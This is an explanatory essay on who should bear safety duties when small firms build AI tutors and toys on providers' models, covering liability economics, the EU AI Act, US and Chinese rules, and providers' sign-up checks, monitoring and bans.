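When several parties could prevent a harm, a principle in law and economics places the duty on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. The idea is usually traced to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's work on accidents. The principle does not depend on blame, so the least-cost avoider may have done nothing wrong.

Suppose a thousand firms build on a model that gives dangerous advice about fireworks. A filter would cost each firm $2,000, or $2 million in total, while the provider could retrain the model for $200,000. The duty should fall on the provider because it is the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm for the least money. Now suppose the advice is dangerous only for children, and only three of the firms serve them. Three filters would cost $6,000, and retraining would make the model worse for the other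 997 firms. The duty should then fall on the three firms, even though the model and its answer are the same.

It is usually easiest for the provider to fix behaviour that is bad in nearly every product, and for the firm to fix behaviour that is bad only in its own. Data leaks are almost by definition the firm's responsibility, unless the provider's tools make them likely.

A store or model provider may be able to find faults more cheaply than the small firms that build on the models. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 on model use to test all 782 custom GPTs, a little over a cent each. They estimate that five minutes of human review would cost about $1.25 per GPT. Their tests covered only three rules and very short exchanges. Developing the method surely cost far more than ten dollars, which is a reason for a store or provider to do it once rather than for a thousand three-person firms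 to try.

The principle works less well when safety depends on both firms. OpenAI could train a model to stay within its limits for longer, and a toymaker could end conversations after twenty minutes. How much each does may depend on what it expects the other to do, and a rule for one can change what both do.

### How a weak rule can make products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to study this problem in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The players are a regulator, a provider that makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist firm that adapts it. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue. The provider builds the model to some level of safety, and the firm can raise that level before the product goes on sale.

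In the simplest version safety is a single number, and revenue rises in step with it. Each company's costs grow with the square of the safety it adds, so early improvements are cheap and later ones expensive. Call the provider's safety level *a* and the finished product's level *b*. With an equal split and all other constants set to 1, the profits are:

- provider: ½*b* − *a*²
- firm: ½*b* − (*b* − *a*)²

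With no rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Both companies stop at 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the firm's product to reach a safety level of at least 0.4 and requires nothing of the provider. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because the provider can now spend nothing on it. The firm has to get from 0 to 0.4 alone, which costs it 0.16 out of revenue of 0.2. It still makes a profit of 0.04, so it stays in business. The provider collects 0.2 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it earned before.

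Before the rule, the provider had no reason to do this. If it had spent nothing, the firm would still have added only 0.25, and the provider would have earned just 0.125. The rule guarantees the firm will make up the shortfall.

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Below 0.375, the provider earns more by carrying on as before. A minimum above 0.5 raises safety but reduces the firm's profit. At 0.6, the provider contributes just enough to keep the firm from quitting, and that profit drops to zero. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak minimum will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue.

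Rules for both companies can work much better. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1.0, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, which is more than with no rule. The companies could not have reached this result through an informal agreement, because each would gain by cutting its own effort once the other had committed.

The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. My 0.4 example holds the revenue split fixed, but in the worked example by Laufer and colleagues, the companies can bargain over the split after learning the rule, and a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49. A small integrator that pays a provider's list price has little chance to bargain, so a fixed split may be more realistic in its case, although providers generally charge by use rather than taking a share of revenue.

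The model also assumes that safer products earn more, which requires buyers to recognise them, and parents choosing a talking toy can't easily do that. And it assumes that a regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum, which the toy tests suggest is hard too.

The biggest difference from real life is probably the number of customers. A provider that serves thousands of firms, most of them not covered by any given rule, would be unlikely to remove safety training from its model because toymakers now have to meet a standard. But it might well skip work that only toymakers need, such as testing how the model behaves in an hour-long conversation with a four-year-old.

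## What does the law require of a small integrator?

Laufer and colleagues imagined a regulator that could set a safety minimum for the provider, the specialist firm or both. American states have aimed their best-known AI safety laws at the largest model developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold.

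SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The homework tutor is far too small to be covered by this law, and any harm it is likely to do would fall far below that threshold.

Other laws do apply to a three-person firm, mostly because of what its product is for and who uses it. For the tutor, the firm would have quite different duties in the EU, California and China.

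### The tutor under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to firms of every size. A company is a "provider" if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The tutor firm is therefore the provider of the tutor, although another company made the model. That company has separate duties as the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", the Act's nearest equivalent to a foundation model. A school that uses the tutor is a "deployer", which means anyone who uses an AI system in the course of their work. A parent who buys the tutor is neither a provider nor a deployer.

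The firm's duties depend mainly on whether its product is "high-risk". The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For educational products, the firm does this assessment itself.

Education is one of eight areas in the Act's list of high-risk uses. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the listed uses include deciding who gets access to education, evaluating learning outcomes and monitoring pupils during tests. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring as its example. A tutor that gives hints at home is probably not high-risk, but a version that marks tests for schools almost certainly is.

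The firm's own sales page could determine whether its tool counts as high-risk. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from an international law firm, explains that a system's intended purpose comes from what its provider writes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under draft guidance that the Commission published in May 2026, a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider rules out the high-risk uses. Advertising a tool with "Helps with any schoolwork, at home or in class" might therefore make it high-risk. The firm could still claim an exemption if the tool only does preparatory work for a human decision. Showing a teacher the relevant answers could qualify, but recommending a grade would not.

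Most companion chatbots fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that the Act does not specifically class language-based companions as high-risk. They can become high-risk if their makers intend them to infer emotions from biometric data such as a user's voice or face. A chatbot that a teenager talks to every night can therefore face lighter rules than software that marks spelling tests.

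### How a firm can take on more duties than it expected

Article 25 of the Act describes three ways in which a firm can become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else first built:

- **Rebranding.** The tutor firm buys an exam-marking system from another company and sells it under its own name.
- **Substantial modification.** The firm changes that marking system in a way that its original conformity assessment did not foresee, and the system remains high-risk.
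- **A new purpose.** The firm takes a general chatbot that was not high-risk and sets it up to mark exams.

The third route matters most to small integrators because their business is giving general tools a particular purpose, which sometimes requires only a new system prompt.

A firm can also become the provider of a model, but only by retraining it on a huge scale. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models sets the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the maths teacher fine-tunes a model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Her worked solutions contain about two million tokens, and the model trains on them three times, for a total of six million. For a given model, computing power grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so she would need about five trillion to reach the threshold,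 more than 800,000 times as many as she used.

Even a firm that crossed the threshold would only have to document its own changes and the new training data. The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, although they do not bind courts.

This threshold spares thousands of harmless projects the paperwork. But it is a poor guide to whether a model is still safe, because the teacher might damage her tutor's safety training while staying far below the threshold.

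### What the model provider must hand over

A small firm can assess its product only if it knows something about the model inside. Under Article 53, model providers must give the firms that build on their models documentation, without waiting to be asked, so that those firms can understand each model's capabilities and limitations. According to the European Commission, the documentation covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and information about its training and testing data.

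That should save the tutor firm some guesswork. But the list does not specifically mention how well the safeguards work after fine-tuning, or how the model behaves an hour into a conversation with a child. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A firm that downloads a smaller open model may therefore get the least information, even though nobody else is monitoring that model.

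An integrator has stronger rights when its product is high-risk. The *Digital Omnibus*, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026. If the tutor firm turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, that company must now share its technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. The company can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious company has good reason to do so in its terms.

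Under a separate provision, suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This provision has no similar opt-out, and the European Union has added fines for breaking either duty. Still, a three-person firm lacks the leverage to negotiate a special contract with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so it will presumably get only the information and access that the standard terms offer.

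### New dates and an easier ride for small firms

The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026) press release. The Omnibus's biggest change was to delay the high-risk rules. The European Union said this was mainly because the technical standards that would help firms comply and the national bodies that would oversee those firms were late.

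| Date | What applies from then | Does it affect the tutor? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities | Yes |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell users they are dealing with AI | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudifier" apps; deadline for older systems to mark AI-generated content | Possibly the marking duty |
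| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including education (originally August 2026) | Only if it assesses pupils for schools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI safety components in products such as toys (originally August 2027) | No |

As of December 2026, the tutor firm's duties under the AI Act are modest, and none requires it to test whether the tutor gives a child dangerous advice. The firm must not manipulate children or exploit their age, and it must make clear that the tutor is a machine. It may have to mark the tutor's output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Mayer Brown reports a possible exemption from marking for content that people consume immediately, if marking is not technically feasible and they know that AI produced the content. The firm must also take steps to support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the Omnibus softened.

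The ban on nudifier apps, which create realistic sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, comes closest to such a requirement. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. An app is illegal if its purpose is to produce such material. It is also illegal if people could foreseeably and repeatedly use it to produce such material without significant technical changes, and the firm has not taken reasonable measures to prevent that. The European Union suggests measures such as output filters, limits on use and systems for detecting abuse. A small firm that builds a photo app on an open-weight model cannot leave this to whoever trained the model, because the ban applies to anyone who puts such an app on the market. If the tutor only produces text about fractions, the ban is unlikely to affect the firm.

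The Omnibus also makes the high-risk rules easier for small firms. They can submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, and outside assessors must accept it. All small and medium-sized firms can now use a simpler version of the quality management system, the internal procedures for keeping a product compliant. Previously only the smallest firms could, so our three-person firm gains less from this change than a company with a hundred employees.

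In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes largely cosmetic, arguing that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. The sixteen extra months still help a small firm, particularly if the missing standards arrive before the new deadline.

The delay also leaves a loophole. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities. A firm that starts selling an exam marker to private schools in November 2027 could therefore avoid the rules that begin in December. But the firm's model provider may replace the underlying model a few months later, and the European Union does not explain whether that would count as a significant change in the exam marker's design.

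### Who would come after the firm in Europe?

National market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that inspect products already on sale, supervise most small integrators in the European Union. They are unlikely to have heard of a maths tutoring app with a few hundred subscribers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, will not normally deal with the app either, because it supervises AI products whose maker also made the model and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

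The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to continue, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Office's power to fine model providers began only on 2 August 2026. No AI Act fine against a small integrator appears to have become public.

The possible fines are small too. For most breaches the Act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and a small firm faces whichever is lower. If the tutor brings in €200,000 a year, the maximum fine is €6,000. An authority can also take the product off the market, which is a much more serious threat.

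European data protection law is harsher, because its maximum fine for serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million after finding that it had no proper legal basis for using people's data and no effective way of keeping children out. The tutor firm stores children's conversations, so for now this older law probably poses the greater financial risk.

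### California's chatbot law and the FTC

California has no general equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk list. Its main law on conversational products is SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in the state, with no exemption for small firms. As enacted, it requires operators to:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, where a reasonable person might think otherwise;
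- have a published procedure for dealing with talk of suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to AI;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York has a similar law, also without a size threshold. It requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thinking and regularly remind users that the companion is not human.

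Whether SB 243 covers the tutor depends on how the firm designed it. The law applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. A tutor that sticks to fractions probably does not qualify. One that remembers the girl's bad day at school and asks about it next time might, so the firm should read the law carefully. California's toy ban uses much the same idea but prohibits the product outright.

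The firm may soon find it harder to avoid knowing its users' ages. Another California law, AB 1043, requires operating systems and app stores to pass a user's age bracket to app developers from 1 January 2027. The law treats a developer that receives this signal as knowing the user's age range. If the app is a companion chatbot, that knowledge may trigger SB 243's duties towards minors.

Federal law already treats the twelve-year-old differently from her older classmates. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a service aimed at children to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal data from anyone under 13. Rules that firms had to follow by April 2026 also require separate consent before the service passes that data to other companies, unless doing so is integral to the service. Sending the girl's question to the model provider for an answer is presumably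 integral, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, does not consider it integral to let the provider train its next model on the question.

The FTC can also pursue firms of any size for deceptive claims, and has done so with several small AI companies. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" but had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. It agreed to pay $193,000. Workado claimed 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, but independent testing on general content found 53%. In 2025, the FTC ordered the company to stop making claims it could not support.

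A third case shows the current limit of the agency's enforcement. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, which sold a writing assistant that could produce detailed fake customer reviews. The case rested on what customers might do with the tool, not on false advertising by Rytr. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency cancelled its order, concluding that its complaint did not support a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

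Deception law gives the tutor firm reason to be careful with phrases such as "proven to raise grades" and "safe for children", but little reason to test the tutor if the firm makes neither claim. A firm that runs a few tests and advertises them may face more legal risk than one that runs no tests and makes no claims.

### China's two-tier registration

China regulates both the model and the product. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public is responsible for what the service produces and must take steps to stop children becoming overly dependent on it. If the service could influence public opinion, a category officials interpret broadly, the company must also obtain a safety assessment and file with the authorities before launch.

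Filing a model is demanding. The technical requirements officials published in 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for at least 90% of a sample of the answers to be acceptable. They also required companies that build on someone else's model to choose one that had already been through filing.

A small integrator usually doesn't have to file a model of its own. If its app directly calls a filed model, it can instead register with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The app must then show users which model it runs on, along with the filing or registration number. Owners of the toys that PIRG tested would have found that information useful. If the tutor's model were fine-tuned on the teacher's worked solutions, registration would probably no longer be enough, because the app would no longer be calling the filed model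 directly.

The regulator counted 302 filed services and 105 registered apps by the end of 2024. By November 2025 there were about 600 services and 300 apps. Both totals have surely grown since, but a few hundred registered apps is tiny for a software industry the size of China's. Many developers of small apps must either fall outside the requirement or be ignoring it.

China also makes app stores do some of the checking. Its 2023 rules on synthetic media require stores to verify an app's safety assessment and filing, and to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Since September 2025, stores must also ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, check their material on how they label it.

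China enforces its rules against small products. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, the authorities reported acting against more than 3,500 AI apps, mini-programs and agents. The campaign's targets included missing registrations. But much of China's system is about political content, so the total doesn't measure how well the system protects a child from bad advice.

### Should the law regulate the small firm or its supplier?

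Williams and colleagues examine this choice for firms that modify models. Regulating those firms directly would let an authority step in when one of them makes a model more dangerous. Well-meaning firms would also know what was expected of them, and even a simple registration duty would help regulators understand the field. But there are thousands of such firms, and fixed compliance costs are hardest for the smallest to bear. Some would leave the market, and others would ignore the rules if they thought they were unlikely to be caught. Many also cannot see enough of the model to find the risks they have created.

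Regulating model providers avoids many of these problems because providers are few, they have money and expertise, and many already monitor customers or restrict fine-tuning. But a regulator may have no power over a customer that removes the safeguards. Providers might also respond by banning modifications altogether or storing everyone's conversations for longer. Most of the possible controls are impractical once a model is available for download.

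A third option is to rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary lawsuits. Williams and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because many small firms lack the resources to follow guidance and victims would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model.

They recommend starting with guidance, putting legal duties on providers, and watching for evidence that modified models cause harm, which was "surprisingly scarce" when they wrote. If such evidence appears, they would regulate only firms that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards or have other reason to believe they have created an unacceptable risk. Those firms would have to register and show that the modified model is acceptably safe.

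The EU has largely followed the advice to start with providers, but its one-third threshold is much cruder than Williams and colleagues' test. Someone who deliberately strips a model's safeguards with fine-tuning that takes little compute stays far below the threshold, but the test would cover them. Neither covers the maths teacher, who weakens the safeguards by accident. The test might cover her if the provider had warned that her kind of fine-tuning was risky, so a clear warning from the provider could matter more than any threshold.

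China's experience suggests that a government can register small firms, at least if it has that much control over its app stores. It also shows that the two approaches can work together, since the lighter registration depends on someone having already tested the model. The low number of registered apps fits the warning about firms that stay away or don't comply, but it doesn't show which is happening.

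A teddy bear can run on an unmodified model and still be unfit for a three-year-old. Williams and colleagues deliberately leave this problem aside, but the companion-chatbot laws address it. Under California's SB 243, a firm's duties depend on what its product does and who is using it, regardless of how the firm built it. That seems the better starting point for most small integrators, because the model's suitability for a particular user is the one thing they can judge better than their supplier.

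## Can model providers police the firms that build on them?

A model provider can stop a product without a statute or a court order by closing the firm's account, which cuts the product off from the model. OpenAI did this to FoloToy, the maker of an AI teddy bear, in November 2025, but only after outsiders had tested the bear. To catch such a product earlier, a provider would have to ask the right questions when a firm signs up or notice problems in the firm's traffic afterwards.

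### Opening an account

OpenAI once checked products before they launched. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company had detailed case-by-case requirements in early 2021 and ruled out tools for generating tweets. Developers later had to submit their apps and wait for approval, until OpenAI dropped the wait in October 2022. On 9 November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped requiring firms to register their apps and said it would look for violations with both automated and manual methods.

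PIRG tried to get developer access from five model providers for *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*, published in March 2026 by PIRG's R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich. It signed up as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to da Costa in *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. That name alone should have prompted the providers to ask about the product. Four of the five asked for little beyond an email address and a credit card number, Landymore reports. Only Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build a chatbot that imitated a talking teddy bear, in under 15 minutes each time.

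| Provider | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Asked about the product at sign-up? | Did PIRG build a bear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | No | Yes |
| Google | 13 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | 18 | Yes, including whether it was for minors | Yes |
| Meta | 13 | No | No |
| xAI | 13 | No | No |

This test covered only initial access to the models. The toy bear was simulated and no children talked to it, so the test can't show whether a provider would notice a real one a month after launch.

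Anthropic's question did not exclude the bear, because Anthropic allows products for minors under extra terms. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewritten version of an NBC News report, says that developers who signed up as individuals rather than organisations were never shown those terms. One of the tutor firm's programmers could easily sign up as an individual to try out an idea and never change the account afterwards.

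PIRG also found more than 20 toys advertised as running on OpenAI's models and five advertised as running on Google's. If the advertising is accurate, only those five clearly broke a provider's terms, since Google forbids developers to build for children and OpenAI doesn't. The accuracy is uncertain because some toymakers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems, and a famous name may help sell a toy whether or not it uses that company's model.

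OpenAI replied to PIRG that minors deserve strong protections and that it has strict policies for every developer who uses its API. It said it acts against developers when it finds violations, and that "we run classifiers to help ensure our services are not used to harm minors". These classifiers are automated filters that sort text by type of content. OpenAI did not explain in its reply why it asks new developers nothing about children. Google and xAI did not answer NBC's request for comment.

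In a campaign email that Giese (2026) reposted as *AI chatbots aren't for kids...so why are they in toys?*, PIRG objected that model providers apply "a completely different set of rules" to developers. Different rules can make sense, because a firm can add safeguards that the provider's own chatbot lacks. But this depends on the firm adding them, and the provider has usually not checked who the firm is.

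Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least have a list of everyone who plans to make a product for children. A dishonest firm could lie to stay off such a list, but the maths teacher wouldn't, and most small integrators are probably more like her. The provider would only need to add one question to a form, and her answer would let it send her the rules for children's products, watch her traffic more closely and warn her when it changes the model.

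### What the developer agrees to

The tutor firm would get a different answer from each of the three providers on whose platforms PIRG built its bears.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* rule out any service directed at under-18s or "likely to be accessed by individuals under the age of 18". The terms date from 23 March 2026, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents, found the same version in force that October (*Gemini API Terms of Service*, 2026). Read literally, the rule covers a large share of consumer apps, because teenagers also use ordinary apps such as those for recipes and train times. Google cannot plausibly enforce it against all of them. If the five toymakers were telling the truth, Google was not enforcing it against talking toys either.

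OpenAI lets the firm use its models but restricts what they can be used for. Under the policy in force since 20 November 2026, its tools "must not be used to endanger anyone under 18". The policy bans, among other things, exposing minors to sexual or violent content, promoting unhealthy dieting to them and encouraging dangerous challenges. OpenAI also bans academic dishonesty, so the tutor should not write a pupil's essay for her. OpenAI largely leaves it to the firm to decide how to prevent these uses. It offers moderation tools, and in March 2026 it released ready-made safety instructions that developers can adapt. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) describes these instructions as a starting point and not a guarantee. OpenAI wrote them with teenagers in mind, so a firm making toys for three-year-olds would have to write many of its own.

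The same policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" but does not define the phrase. OpenAI permits developers to evaluate models, so a firm can presumably test its own tutor. It is less clear whether outsiders can test another company's toy, which is how most of the known faults in toys were found.

Anthropic lets firms build on its models if they meet certain conditions. Its *Usage Policy* requires every consumer chatbot to disclose that it is AI. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026). Firms whose products serve minors must also follow separate guidelines, in which Anthropic suggests age verification, content filters, monitoring, and advice to young users on safe use. Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, which it expects these firms to use, and it promises periodic audits.

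The usage policy makes the guidelines compulsory, but the guidelines mostly describe what firms "should" do. A firm risks suspension if its violation rate stays high or if it fails to add the safeguards when Anthropic asks. A firm with none of these safeguards could therefore keep its account as long as Anthropic sees few violations.

Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses are firmer. If a product gives someone personal legal, medical or financial advice, or helps decide about their job, home or schooling, a qualified person must review each recommendation before anyone relies on it, and the person affected must know that AI was involved. The rule normally covers grading an exam that decides whether a pupil graduates, but not giving hints about fractions. It also covers treating a mental health condition, which counts as medical, but not general content about stress or sleep. OpenAI similarly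 requires a licensed professional to be involved when a tool gives tailored advice that needs a licence. A three-person firm with a counselling app must therefore pay a clinician or limit the app to general tips, and it will be tempted to avoid both by labelling its counselling "wellness".

All three companies leave responsibility for the finished product with the firm. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* argues that the developer controls the design, the users and the flow of content, and is therefore "best positioned to address risks specific to your deployment". The developer does know the product best, but may not have anyone with the time and skill to use that knowledge. Anthropic does point small firms to Pathways, a free programme from an industry group called the Tech Coalition, which offers templates for a child safety programme. Pathways covers sexual exploitation,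 so a toymaker would still have to deal with questions about knives and matches without help.

### What the provider sees in the traffic

Once the product is running, the provider relies on filters. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes automated systems that scan use of the Gemini API for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. If a developer's project keeps looking suspicious, Google may have an employee review it. For this monitoring, Google stores the prompts, any context that came with them and the model's replies for 55 days.

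Provider monitoring has gaps, and some of them favour larger customers. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default from one form of prompt logging, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. These customers probably have lawyers and safety staff, but the exemption shows that a provider may choose not to look at traffic it could technically read.

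The provider can read the system prompt and the conversation, but it doesn't see the product's packaging, advertisements or app age rating. If a toymaker prints "ages 3+" on the box and writes a system prompt that never mentions children, the provider won't see the intended age range. If another company turns the child's speech into text, the provider also can't hear how young the voice sounds.

A model provider also sees only its own part of the product. When one of Kumma's owners switched to Mistral's model, OpenAI would have stopped receiving requests from that bear. If a toymaker runs its own filter on each reply before the toy speaks, the provider cannot tell whether a bad reply reached a child or the filter caught it.

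These gaps matter because much of what is unsuitable for a child is fine for an adult. A filter for sexually explicit text should have caught the worst of what Kumma told PIRG's researchers, regardless of the user's age. But telling someone that the knives are in the kitchen drawer is alarming only if that person is a young child, and the provider can't spot that problem unless it knows what the product is.

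The system prompt is often the best clue to a product's audience, because firms tend to tell the model whom it is talking to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has 100,000 business customers, of whom 200 make products for young children. A classifier that reads system prompts finds 90% of the 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the other customers, producing 180 correct flags and 998 false ones. At five minutes each, one employee could review all 1,178 in about 98 hours. The classifier would miss any firm whose prompt didn't indicate that its users were young children. Still, finding most of the children's products on a platform looks like a few weeks' work, and the provider would not have to read any child's conversation to do it.

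Monitoring works best on material that is illegal in every product. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). Of these reports, 12,614 came from matching files against fingerprints of known abuse images. Only 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or a child at imminent risk, which a provider usually has to work out from context. Some of the difference must reflect how common each kind of case is, but matching a known file is also far easier than judging a conversation.

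Providers can also see a little more if the firm helps. OpenAI and Anthropic both let a developer attach a code to each request that identifies a user without revealing their name. If a subscriber to a tutoring app keeps asking for bomb recipes, the provider can trace the requests to that one user and need not suspect the whole firm. This protects the firm from its customers' misuse, but it doesn't protect children from the app because the code doesn't include the user's age.

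### Warnings, bans and appeals

Under its policy, Anthropic may warn a customer, slow, limit, or suspend its access, or close its account. OpenAI warns that rule-breakers may lose access or face "other penalties". Both companies allow appeals.

Anthropic's published figures show a steep rise in account bans. The company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to Anthropic (2025), 1.45 million in the second half, as it reported in January 2026, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. In that last period it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so roughly one appeal in nine succeeded.

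We can learn almost nothing about small integrators from these totals. Anthropic does not separate people who chat with Claude from firms that build on it, or break the bans down by reason. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations as one ground for a ban, alongside breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported country. Most of the 11.4 million could be bulk-registered accounts that never belonged to a real product. Anthropic's report does not include the figures that matter here: how many firms lost access because of what their product did to its users, and how many of those cases the provider found by itself.

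### Coming back under another name

One of Landymore's explanations was that FoloToy might have opened a second account. Anthropic forbids this, and also forbids others from giving a banned firm access. But a provider can enforce a ban only if it recognises the firm when it returns, and an email address and a card number are poor evidence of who someone is.

Providers can check identity when they want to. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking developers for a government-issued ID before giving them access to some of its most advanced models, and it allowed each ID to verify only one organisation every 90 days. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages also include an article on identity verification. A banned founder could borrow a colleague's passport, but that is harder than signing up with a new email address.

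Banks and the agents who set up companies have had to identify their customers for decades, and their record is discouraging. For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested company-formation agents roughly as PIRG tested AI companies. Posing as customers, some of them obviously risky, they sent more than 7,400 emails to agents in 182 countries asking for an untraceable company. International rules required the agents to ask for proof of identity. In 48% of the replies, the agent did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% the agent did not ask for any. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain, apparently because they had faced more outside pressure.

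An identity check also achieves little if nobody watches the account afterwards. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 after prosecutors found that it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years.

Those checks were used against professional criminals, though. A toymaker with a brand, a website and a warehouse of stock would find it harder to disappear, and a provider that knew the company's registered name could search for its products online. Since June 2023, American law has required online marketplaces to verify the bank account, tax number and contact details of sellers who pass a certain volume of sales. It is hard to tell how many banned sellers this keeps out, but a model provider could use a similar threshold, letting anyone build a toy in 15 minutes and asking for identity documents once the toy has a few hundred users.

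### Resellers and open-weight models

A firm can also buy access through a middleman, who takes requests from many small customers and passes them to the provider under a single account. The provider sees a homework tutor, a toy and a dating app as one large customer. If the toy causes a problem, the provider must either persuade the middleman to act or cut off all three products.

Companies now need OpenAI's approval before offering a service that gives others direct access to its models, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). A product that only runs on an OpenAI model does not need approval. Anthropic bans unauthorised resale, including services that misrepresent which product is making the requests. A provider could make approval conditional on each middleman knowing its own customers and passing on their details. OpenAI's public policy does not include that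 condition, and the approval rule is too new to have a track record.

A firm can escape a provider's oversight more completely by switching to an open-weight model, because then no provider sees the traffic. The best open-weight models trail the leading companies' models by some months, which matters for hard research but hardly at all for a toy bear that talks about dinosaurs. A ban is therefore unlikely to deter a toymaker determined to carry on. It is more of a threat to a firm like the homework tutor's, which would have to choose a new model, rent computers to run it and rewrite its system prompt in the middle of the school term.

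This escape route also complicates the case for strict terms. Rachel Franz of Fairplay wants AI companies to keep their models out of children's products entirely. If every large provider did so, some toymakers would give up, and others would move to models that nobody outside the firm monitors. Anthropic's approach of asking first for better safeguards keeps the toy on a model that someone outside the firm can monitor, but this helps only if someone does. After the November 2026 toy tests, Cross still complained to reporters that AI companies "leave it up to unvetted third parties to make it safe", Daily Voice reported.

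### The price of saying no

Lost fees are a weak reason for a provider to go easy on a small integrator. Suppose the tutor has 500 pupils who each ask 100 questions a month, and each exchange uses 2,000 tokens. That makes 100 million tokens a month. At an assumed price of one dollar per million, the provider would lose only $100 a month in fees by refusing the tutor.

Checking the tutor would not cost much either. At the rate Rodriguez and colleagues estimated for human review, half an hour would cost $7.50. Someone who knows about child safety would charge several times that, but the provider could still recover the cost within a month or two.

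Delay is the bigger worry, because developers try out ideas in an evening and a provider that makes them wait for approval will lose some of them to a rival that doesn't. OpenAI ended its waiting period just before the market began growing rapidly. The disadvantage would mostly disappear if every large provider asked the same questions, but no provider gains by being the first to ask a long list of them. Anthropic asks two questions at sign-up, which at least shows that a short list is commercially viable.

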